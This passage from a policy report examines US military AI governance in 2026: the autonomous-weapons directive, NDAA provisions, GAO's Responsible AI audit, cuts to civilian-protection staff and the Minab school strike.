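That distinction may not help much in practice. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and all of these models are partly unpredictable. Anthropic stood out most clearly for its open disagreement with the Pentagon. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure of their status. CCIA represents technology companies and had backed Anthropic in court, but its concern follows from the majority's reasoning.

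Vendors can still negotiate limits. OpenAI obtained written restrictions on domestic surveillance in March, the same week Hegseth designated Anthropic. Michael's "very close" email suggests that the Pentagon might have accepted some version of Anthropic's limits too. But unless the full appeals court or Congress narrows the 2018 act, the Pentagon may respond to a developer's final refusal by excluding that developer from other companies' military work.

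## Autonomous-weapons rules and the limits Congress has tried to set

Anthropic's refusal to allow lethal autonomous warfare drew new attention to the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09. The directive allows the military to build weapons that choose their own targets if they pass certain tests and reviews. As the Congressional Research Service points out, it neither bans such weapons nor requires a person to control each one directly, though news reports have often claimed one or the other.

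### Human judgment, not human control

The U.S. Department of Defense's current directive, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." In a 2018 paper, the US government said "appropriate" is a flexible term that can vary by weapon, by type of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon.

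Human judgment can come well before an attack. A commander might study a stretch of sea, conclude that the only ships there are enemy warships, and launch a missile that finds and attacks them without further human approval.

OpenAI's contract limits autonomous weapons only where law or policy "requires human control." The directive requires human judgment rather than control, so the Pentagon could argue that the clause does not cover a weapon that has passed its reviews.

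The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets without further help from an operator once someone has activated it.
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon does the same, but an operator can step in and stop it.

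A weapon is autonomous if its operator sets it to attack any tank of a certain model, because the operator has not selected a specific group of targets. Picking out a particular column of tanks would count as selecting one. By this test, the Shrike drone from the Drone Dominance competition is semi-autonomous when its operator marks the target, even if the drone finishes the attack alone.

The military must test all these weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat them. Each weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get new instructions. Operators need controls they can understand, with clear steps for switching functions on and off. If a weapon is later changed, testers must check that its safety features still work.

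The directive requires the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels," and states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target.

### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Most autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering (Emil Michael) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes Michael's place on the panel.

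Four kinds of weapons skip these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks by hitting objects, such as incoming missiles;
- supervised weapons that hit objects to protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- weapons that use nonlethal, nonkinetic force against objects, for example by disabling a drone's electronics.

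The directive does not apply to mines, cyber tools or unarmed drones. A Pentagon official said in 2023 that it also did not cover early science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense.

In cases of "urgent military need," the deputy secretary may waive one or both of the senior reviews. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. But the waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the military would still have to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it.

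Outsiders disagree about whether these rules are enough. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) credited the Pentagon with taking its procedures seriously but called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical and legal dangers. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations want a ban. The US government has opposed a ban and argued in 2018 that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and spare civilians.

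Little public evidence exists on how well the reviews work. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through these reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed that the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

### A swarm under review

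Suppose the Army wants a swarm of 30 small drones to find and destroy mobile rocket launchers. A commander sets a search area of 100 square kilometers, a time limit of 40 minutes and the type of target. Enemy jamming will probably cut the radio link, so the drones identify the launchers and divide them up among themselves.

The swarm is autonomous because the commander chose a type of target rather than particular launchers. No exemption applies because the drones are attacking, not defending a base or vehicle.

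The Army could build and fly early prototypes without asking the three officials. For a program of this size, formal development begins only after engineers have completed a preliminary design review, and tests and exercises do not count as fielding. After that, the reviewers would have to answer questions like these:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Can the commander set the area, time limit and type of target? | Have trained crews shown that they can use the settings properly? |
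| Ending the attack | Will a drone that has lost its link stop when time runs out? | Did it stop in realistic tests with jamming? |
| Risk to others | Does the design account for fuel trucks that look like launchers? | How often did the drones make this mistake in tests with decoys? |
| Faults | Does the design limit failures and protect against hacking? | Is someone monitoring for new problems, and can engineers reprogram the drones quickly? |
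| Law and ethics | Have lawyers done a preliminary review, and is there a plan to follow the Pentagon's AI principles? | Have lawyers finished their review, and will the swarm's use follow the principles? |

The answers depend on good testing, but the independent testing office that sets standards for these tests has lost much of its staff.

The approval would cover only the swarm the officials reviewed. Retraining the drones to attack radars as well, or moving them from open desert to a city, would require both reviews again if the change was substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval. A smaller update would need only more testing. The directive gives no numerical threshold, so officials would have to judge each case.

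Drones that learn during a mission, like those Swarm Forge sought, fit poorly into this system because they could acquire new targets after their last review, when no one would be able to test the change.

Michael's position is also awkward because his organization runs Swarm Forge and he votes on whether autonomous weapons enter development. But either of the other two officials can block him, and he has no vote on fielding them.

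### The update due in September 2026

In NSPM-11, Trump gave Hegseth until September 3, 2026 to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that. The stated aims were to account for AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities" and ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, Institute for Law & AI commentary, 2026).

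These aims could support either tighter or looser rules. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, feared looser ones. He asked Hegseth in a June letter how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgment. His concern was reasonable, because Trump had told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI in the same memorandum, and Hegseth had already listed testing among the possible "blockers."

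No updated directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The U.S. Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 25, 2023 version on August 13, and no new version appears to have been announced since.

Hegseth may have issued an update without releasing it. The department keeps the text of some directives behind a login, though it still lists their titles. He would have had to notify the defense committees within 30 days, but the law does not require that notice to be public. The public therefore cannot tell whether the rules have changed, and the 2023 text is the latest available.

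### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

An update could also change what the directive covers. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although the decision to strike may come from software running elsewhere that can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to attack. They want "autonomous weapon" to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or controls one from outside.

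Bondar and Mande draw their main evidence from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. A single small attack drone can require three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software that coordinates hundreds of drones would save much of this labor, but it could also remove the people who now decide whether to attack. They write that no one has yet fielded a drone that handles every step itself, though Russia has come closest with its V2U. They want the US military to experiment with autonomy sooner, so their wider definition is not an attempt to slow that work.

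The Army's swarm could instead be designed so that the drones only fly to coordinates they receive, while software at headquarters finds launchers in satellite images and sends the drones after them. A program office could then call each drone an ordinary guided weapon and the headquarters system mere software, and conclude that neither needs senior review, even though together they would select and attack targets with no person involved.

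The 2023 definition arguably covers this arrangement already, because it depends on what the operator does, not where the computer is. Mentioning software explicitly would make it harder to avoid review by splitting a weapon into two parts.

Elsewhere in the paper, Bondar and Mande would go further and include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction." That could cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers, and three senior officials could not usefully review every such tool.

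In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by the law and policy site *Just Security*, Tan (2026) favors tightening the existing definitions over replacing them. Tan thinks the underlying problem is a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The two positions are closer than they appear, since CSIS's proposal also keeps the test of whether a system can select and engage targets by itself. A short amendment stating when software meets that test would address most of CSIS's concern without a new policy.

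Neither approach would do much about people trusting software too readily. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) recounts a dispute over whether Claude was to blame for the missile attack on an Iranian school. The technology scholar Kevin Baker put more of the blame on Maven and the officials behind it, arguing that the system had relied on old information. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016.

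If a person approves each strike, Maven is not an autonomous weapon even under CSIS's proposed definition. A commander who has seconds to check a target may still miss an error in the database.

### What Congress enacted for 2026

In the 2026 NDAA, Congress again asked for information about autonomous weapons without restricting them. Trump signed the law on December 18, 2025 (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). Section 1061 requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate the waiver's duration. It must be unclassified, though the secretary can add a classified annex.

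The requirement has no end date and also applies to "any successor directive," so it would still apply if Hegseth reissued the policy under a new number. Congress also added legal reviews to the annual reports it receives on lethal autonomous weapons.

Section 1061 still leaves gaps. As Basumallik and colleagues note, the Pentagon does not have to send a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. Hegseth could also reduce the need for waivers by exempting more weapons from senior review. Congress would learn of that change through the separate notice required by the 2024 NDAA, but only after he had made it.

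The other main AI provisions of the 2026 law mostly order the Pentagon to create teams and write policies:

| Section | Requirement | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1513 | Security standards for AI contractors | Progress report by June 16, 2026 |
| 1533 | Team to oversee AI models and write a framework for assessing them | Team by June 1, 2026; framework by June 1, 2027; major systems assessed by January 1, 2028 |
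| 1534 | Task force on AI sandboxes | Task force by April 1, 2026; briefing to Congress by August 1, 2026 |
| 1535 | AI Futures Steering Committee | Committee by April 1, 2026; report to Congress by January 31, 2027 |

Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess only "major" systems, meaning those in operational use with at least 500 users a year. A targeting tool for 50 specialists could escape the mandatory assessment, although its mistakes might matter far more than those of an office assistant with a million users. The timetable is also slow. Hegseth wants the military to have new models within 30 days of release, so it could replace a model many times before the first assessments are due.

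In section 1513, Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefits of reducing security risks. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this instruction with Hegseth's "Speed Wins" and suggest that lawmakers may have to press him to take the security risks seriously.

The steering committee created by section 1535 has the broadest task, which is to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Its members must forecast how the technology will develop, study what adversaries might do with it, and recommend safeguards that keep appropriate decisions under human control. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee.

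Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due. Republican Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans. As of June 30, there was no public evidence that the Pentagon had set up the committee, though the law did not require an announcement.

### The Senate and House proposals for 2027

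Both armed services committees wrote new rules on autonomous weapons into their drafts of the 2027 NDAA. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the House committee approved its bill on June 4, 2026. Trump signed NSPM-11 the next day. The House bill would give the Pentagon a year after enactment to update its policy. The updated policy would have to "preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force" and include ways to identify who authorizes, supervises and ends each use.

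The Senate committee finished its draft on June 10 and went much further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that senators kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." They added that commanders and operators must be able "to exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." To make this more concrete, they would require each system to:

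- allow human supervision and give people a way to intervene or stop it;
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- give its controllers enough data to monitor it;
- record the data and logic it used to select targets;
- comply with the law of armed conflict, treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The Senate draft would also write the directive's senior reviews into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It would forbid using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. NSPM-11's public text dropped Biden's protection for the human role in nuclear decisions, so the ban would restore a similar limit and make it harder to remove. The draft does not include Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from helping to select nuclear targets.

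O'Shaughnessy and Oyer credit the "ultimate human responsibility" language to an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot. The Arms Control Association traces most of the committee's text to a bill by senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and says the text also includes substantial parts of a bill Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the language, and the committee voted 18 to 9 to send the whole defense bill to the Senate. Kelly voted against the bill because of its $1.15 trillion cost and Trump's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress.

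Under Kelly's amendment, "appropriate" human judgment would not mean a person approving every shot, and the senators largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons. Trump could also keep his order for an update, as long as the new version met the statute's requirements. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore overstate the amendment's reach when they write that it would effectively override his order by keeping people involved in lethal force.

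The more detailed requirements could still affect what the Army does. Its swarm is supposed to keep working after jamming cuts the radio link, when nobody can supervise it or take manual control. The Pentagon might argue that a preset time limit counts as a fail-safe and that supervision before the link fails is enough. If lawmakers or Pentagon lawyers rejected that reading, the Army would have to find a more resilient link or stop the attack when the swarm lost contact. The record of how the drones chose their targets would help investigators after a mistake, though drones that destroy themselves would need to send it back first.

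The Senate draft also does not mention the directive's waiver. If it became law as written, lawyers would have to decide whether the deputy secretary could still waive a senior review in an emergency. Congress would do better to settle this in the text, either by limiting the waiver to narrow circumstances and a fixed period or by ending it.

Neither committee's rules appear to have become law by early December 2026. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the NDAA by its Senate bill number, S. 4784 (the House version is H.R. 8800). No final compromise appears to be public, so it is unclear which of the committees' provisions, including Kelly's language, have survived.

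The bill also matters for Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The Senate committee's summary of its bill describes a provision "permitting" a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, while the Arms Control Association says the provision requires one.

### What a statute would add

Today Hegseth could sign a new version of Directive 3000.09 that drops the review before fielding, and notify Congress a month later. If Congress enacted the Senate committee's text, he or any later secretary or president would first have to persuade lawmakers to change the law.

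A statute would also narrow every "any lawful use" contract at once. If Congress prohibited AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, for example, no such contract would permit it.

But a statute would still let Pentagon officials decide what level of human judgment is "appropriate" for a particular weapon. Congress can demand reports and withhold money, but it has to notice a problem first. The Senate draft would give the independent testing office more responsibility for autonomous weapons in the same year that the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

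A detailed law could also become outdated as the technology changes. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting new rules expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit them. This would keep the rules current but give up some of the permanence of a statute, since the limits would lapse if Congress failed to agree on a renewal. It might be better to make the basic duties permanent, such as senior review and the nuclear prohibition, and put an expiry date only on the technical requirements.

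## Whether responsible-AI safeguards were weakened or kept

The Pentagon still has most of its own written AI rules from January 2025, but it has lost many of the people who applied them. The rules do little without people to write safety requirements into programs, notice when a fielded model starts to fail, or check that a building on a target list is still a barracks.

### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

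The most thorough public evidence is a report on Responsible AI that GAO published on October 14, 2026. Senators requested the review in 2024, and GAO began work that September, so its auditors saw the program under both Biden and Trump.

They questioned officials, examined the AI office's records and surveyed ten parts of the department: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

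The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). It ended on the day Feinberg moved the AI office under Michael and five months before Hegseth signed his AI strategy, so its answers are little help in judging the strategy's effects, although GAO updated its project summaries through March 2026. GAO cautioned that the ten cases cannot be used to estimate how common a problem is across the department. Officials said the department's reported total of 378 AI uses is probably too low.

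All ten organizations had taken at least one step to govern their project. Nine had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to define what oversight would involve.

The projects themselves followed the guidelines less closely. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, the six areas of work that Hicks named in 2021. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment.

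A requirement is something a developer has to deliver. One that fits the tenets might be that target-recognition software must show operators how confident it is in each identification. A project without such requirements can still be safe, because good engineers may add and test the feature anyway, but the Pentagon created the Responsible AI program so that safety would not depend on who was on the team.

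The answers about monitoring are more worrying because a model's accuracy can decline after testing. If a project's own office does not know who is checking for that decline, there may be no one doing it.

Some obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. The Air Force reported that it had too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models. The Air Force's problem is likely to grow as Hegseth pushes commercial models into every part of the department.

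### Three people for ten jobs

The AI office's Responsible AI Division was supposed to help with these problems by building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and by removing policy obstacles. A 2023 memorandum gave it ten positions, including one for an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring after its move.

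GAO found that the shortage had slowed the program. The AI office's records from April 2026 listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the Responsible AI pathway as incomplete, nearly four years after Hicks signed it.

The department has also had a Responsible AI Working Council since May 2021, where the services and agencies compare methods and settle common problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. AI office officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risk. Those were worthwhile safety projects, but the division evidently had too few people to both do them and organize meetings.

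Officials in four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the 2022 plan. The Air Force was building its own oversight system and struggled to find out what others had already tried. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that the council "is at risk of lapsing again."

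GAO recommended that the AI office issue a charter for the council and address the division's need for staff. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026.

The department's agreement commits it to little, because GAO lists no completion date for either recommendation. No charter appears to be public as of early December. The Pentagon renamed the AI office a month after the report came out, and it is unclear whether the division has kept its structure or its three employees.

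Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Oliverio that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI." The Pentagon had made a similar case for the program in 2022. If it was right, leaving seven of ten posts empty works against faster adoption.

### What had gone wrong before 2025

Trump inherited some of these failures. The council stopped meeting while Biden was still president and started again under Hegseth. Auditors had also been complaining about the Pentagon's management of AI for years:

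- In 2022 GAO reviewed nine Pentagon strategies and plans related to AI and found that they did not fully describe the resources needed or the risks of adopting the technology. The department's inventory of AI projects left out classified ones.
- In December 2023 GAO asked for a timeline for defining and identifying the AI workforce. The Pentagon later promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had told GAO nothing further.
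- In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found that two basic documents setting out the AI office's role had still been drafts that June. Other parts of the department did not clearly know what the office was responsible for.

The Pentagon has since issued a directive defining the AI office's responsibilities, which GAO cites in its 2026 report.

The second Trump administration is responsible for other failures. Officials said they could not hire because of the restructuring that Feinberg ordered. According to the Congressional Research Service, Feinberg's memorandum presented the restructuring as a way to carry out the AI Action Plan's call for adoption. The plan also called for the Pentagon to keep refining its Responsible AI guidance, which is difficult for a staff of three to do.

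No count of unfinished efforts from January 2025 appears to be public, so it is unclear how much of the delay in the 29 efforts arose under each administration. The number of Responsible AI posts already vacant when Trump took office does not appear to be public either.

### The civilian-protection staff

Other safeguards, outside the AI office, more directly affect who dies in a strike. If a database labels a school as a barracks, software that reads the database perfectly will still present the school as a target. Testing the model would not reveal the mistake, so someone has to know what is actually at the site.

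The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response program had teams at the combatant commands that mapped population, buildings and services, challenged proposed strikes, and assessed reports of civilian deaths afterward. Congress had required a policy on civilian casualties, and CIVIC, an advocacy group for civilians in war, notes that work on it began under the first Trump administration. The Pentagon issued the policy in December 2023, by which time Congress had also required a permanent Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support the commands with research and training.

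The program had problems before Trump returned to office. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reviewed the 2022 action plan, which set 133 tasks under 11 objectives. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not name the offices leading each task until December 2024. Even so, by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four.

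That month, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed major changes to the program. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department had already begun scaling back the program. The steering committee stopped meeting, commands lost or reassigned staff, and officials stopped funding a database of civilian harm that was months from its first use. By the plan's deadline in September 2025, none of the 11 objectives was fully complete.

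Senior commanders had advised against the cuts to the civilian-protection program. In early 2025 Hegseth asked them to choose between losing 65% of the staff, keeping one small office in Washington, and ending the program, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Nine chose the 65% cut, which preserved the most. Two refused all three options and asked to keep everything. Central Command warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification."

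The program shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it needed at least nine, but it had only one when the war with Iran began. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, an analysis from CIVIC, puts the team's earlier size at about ten but also reports that one person remained.

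The Civilian Protection Center's staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports, from an unreleased Pentagon document, that the center also scrapped its records database that year and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. The assistant could help nine people sort through many allegations, but it cannot compare new allegations with records that no one has kept, and so small a staff is less likely to catch its errors. No test results for the assistant appear to be public.

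Funding for the program has also nearly disappeared. A joint assessment in 2024 estimated that the action plan needed $72.8 million. Congress provided $11.6 million for fiscal 2026 after the Pentagon cut its own request, and the 2027 request appears to include no money for the program.

The program may partly recover. In April 2026, Under Secretary for Policy Elbridge Colby proposed rebuilding it with 70 full-time staff and moving the center from the Army to the Joint Staff, where it would be closer to operations. The commanders endorsed the idea, but no decision appears to be public.

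### The military's lawyers

Hegseth also fired the military's top lawyers in 2025. The Intercept (2026) lists the firings among the measures that weakened civilian protection, because these lawyers advise leaders on the law of armed conflict.

The removal of senior lawyers did not end legal review. Directive 3000.09 still requires lawyers to examine autonomous weapons, and lower-ranking lawyers still advise commanders. The more plausible danger is that those lawyers become reluctant to object after seeing their superiors removed. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because legal advice on targets is usually secret. No public evidence shows that a lawyer approved a particular AI-assisted strike out of fear.

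### What is known about AI in Venezuela

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The following month, news outlets reported that the military had used Claude in the operation. This was probably the operation that came up in Anthropic's court cases.

The public record does not show what the military used Claude for, and summarizing documents in Spanish carries very different risks from recommending which building to enter. Amodei did not object to the use, which suggests that Anthropic did not believe the military had crossed either of the company's limits, but Anthropic could not see the military's requests.

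In May the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of how Southern Command, which covers Central and South America, chooses and attacks targets. The evaluation may provide more evidence, but no findings appear to be public.

### Iran and the Minab school

There is much better evidence that AI played a large part in the war with Iran, because commanders relied heavily on Maven in the opening strikes. That evidence does not establish what Maven contributed to any one strike.

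The worst known error came on the first day, February 28, 2026, when a missile strike destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian health officials counted more than 165 dead, most of them under 12, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Turse gives a total of more than 150. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress that the damage matched an American strike and American munitions.

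According to early accounts of the military's investigation, outdated US intelligence was to blame. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The Pentagon had not released the investigation by late August, and no full version appears to be public now.

This supports the conclusion that American forces hit the school because of old information, but it does not establish that AI caused the strike. Outdated information can lead to deadly mistakes without AI, as it did in 1999, when American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied partly on old maps.

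AI could have contributed in several ways. Maven might have displayed the old entry without showing its age, or ranked the site above others. A language model might have dropped a warning when summarizing a report. Fast software might also have sent officers so many targets that they had only moments to check each one. Kevin Baker argues that Maven and the officials behind it deserve more blame than Claude. His argument is serious, but nobody outside the investigation can confirm it.

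In June, however, Michael said that people develop target lists "independent of AI." If that was true in February, software did not put the school on the list. But Michael oversees Maven, and he was describing the general practice and did not explain this strike. Maven could also have passed along an error that a person had entered years earlier.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing when someone last checked the entry for the school, which systems handled it, and how much time the approving officer had to review it.

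The effect of the staff cuts is equally unproved. In an April letter, eleven Democratic senators linked the strike to the loss of civilian-protection staff. Their suspicion is reasonable, since Central Command had predicted this kind of mistake a year earlier and then lost nearly all its specialists. But even a full team might not have reviewed this target before the opening strikes of a war.

The cuts have more clearly damaged the military's ability to learn from its mistakes. Officials told Turse that the center's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. When a senator asked Cooper about nearly 40 reported strikes on schools and hospitals in Iran, he said the command had not looked into them. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend doing so, and that only Minab matched an American strike. A weekend is very little time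 to review nearly 40 cases, and a quick check might miss any role faulty software played.

### Did the administration dismantle the safeguards?

Wes Bryant, who led the center's assessments of civilian harm until the Pentagon pushed him out in 2025, thinks the program survives mainly so that officials can claim to be following the law. He told Turse that most of the remaining staff's work was "being thrown into the wind" and called the inspector general's critical report a "whitewash," according to The Intercept (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democrats accused the administration of gutting civilian protection, "potentially in violation of federal law," ProPublica reported. Representative Adam Smith told the Army secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

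The inspector general was more careful, finding that the department "may not comply" with its policy, which federal law requires. But Bryant and the lawmakers are close to right about the practical damage. The program has lost its database, about nine-tenths of its staff and most of its money, so it cannot do what it did in 2024.

Trump also dismantled Biden's framework of prohibited and high-impact uses, rescinding it with NSM-25. The Responsible AI program still exists, though it has too few people and an uncertain future. Hegseth never repealed the ethical principles, and the council began meeting again during his tenure. In September 2026, the Pentagon added new duties to benchmark and monitor AI in the software it buys.

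### Do law and command responsibility fill the gap?

In his reply to the inspector general, Colby argued that the Pentagon had complied with one statute on civilian harm by naming a senior official for the subject, and with another because the center was still open and had full-time staff. Michael Horowitz, the former official who saw "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11, makes a broader and better case that safeguards on AI were kept. Trump kept commanders responsible for what their systems do and required agencies to test all the AI they adopt.

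The law of armed conflict still requires troops to distinguish civilians from fighters and take precautions to protect them, whatever software they use. The Pentagon has a directive to enforce that law. Congress did not grant the Pentagon's May 2025 request for a repeal affecting the civilian-harm program, so the program's center and policy both remain.

The safeguards are weakest where offices still have duties but may be unable to carry them out. The inspector general rejected Colby's reading because the first statute also requires the official to oversee compliance and the second assigns the center specific work, so keeping an office open is not enough to comply with either. Testing has the same problem because the independent testing office has lost much of its staff.

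Command responsibility is also an odd argument for doing without specialists, because the commanders who would have to answer for mistaken strikes wanted to keep them. Commanders are mostly held responsible after people have died, and only if an investigation identifies who made the mistake. No such investigation of Minab has been made public yet.

In his April 2026 proposal, Colby argued for 70 staff partly because the department needed people to investigate civilian harm, report to Congress and pay those it had hurt.

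### Were the earlier safeguards ever strong?

Human Rights Watch had already called Directive 3000.09 an "inadequate response" in 2023, when Biden was president. The audits from 2022 to 2024 suggest that the Responsible AI program was also inadequate, though neither GAO nor the inspector general drew so broad a conclusion. The plan relied on a tiny central staff and left most of the work to the services. Biden's framework came too late for it to operate for a normal year under a president who supported it.

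Hegseth did not inherit a working system of checks. Four of the ten projects GAO reviewed had no requirements that matched the tenets, and the department had been neglecting its coordinating council since before he arrived.

The argument fails for civilian protection, however, because Trump's Pentagon broke up a program that had begun to work. That program was also late and badly coordinated, but it had trained people working in the commands, and generals who used their work thought it improved their targeting. CIVIC counted more than 160 specialists by the end of 2024.

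A weak safeguard can still be worth keeping. Biden's framework was hard to enforce, but it prohibited officials from using AI to estimate civilian casualties without rigorous testing.

### The safeguards in December 2026

In the table, "kept on paper" means that the written rule or body survives, whether or not it works well.

| Safeguard | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethical principles of 2020 | Kept on paper | No public repeal, though Hegseth ordered the AI office to align its guidance with his strategy |
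| Responsible AI pathway | Kept on paper | 29 of 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026 |
| Responsible AI Working Council | Kept on paper | Resumed meeting in August 2025; no charter when GAO reported |
| Responsible AI Division | Understaffed | Three of ten posts filled in February 2026 |
| NSM-25 and its framework | Rescinded | Ended June 5, 2026 |
| Replacement policy for AI in national security systems | Unknown | Due September 3, 2026; none apparent in public |
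| Directive 3000.09 | Kept on paper | 2023 text is the latest public version; update overdue or unpublished |
| Independent operational testing (DOT&E) | Understaffed | Well over half the civilian staff cut in 2025 |
| Civilian-harm policy | Kept on paper | Pentagon review due by the end of December 2026 |
| Civilian Protection Center and command teams | Understaffed | About two dozen people left from just under 200; partial revival proposed |
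| Law-of-war duties | Kept on paper | Law and Pentagon directive still in force |
| Independent legal advice to commanders | Unknown | Top lawyers fired in 2025; effect on later advice not public |
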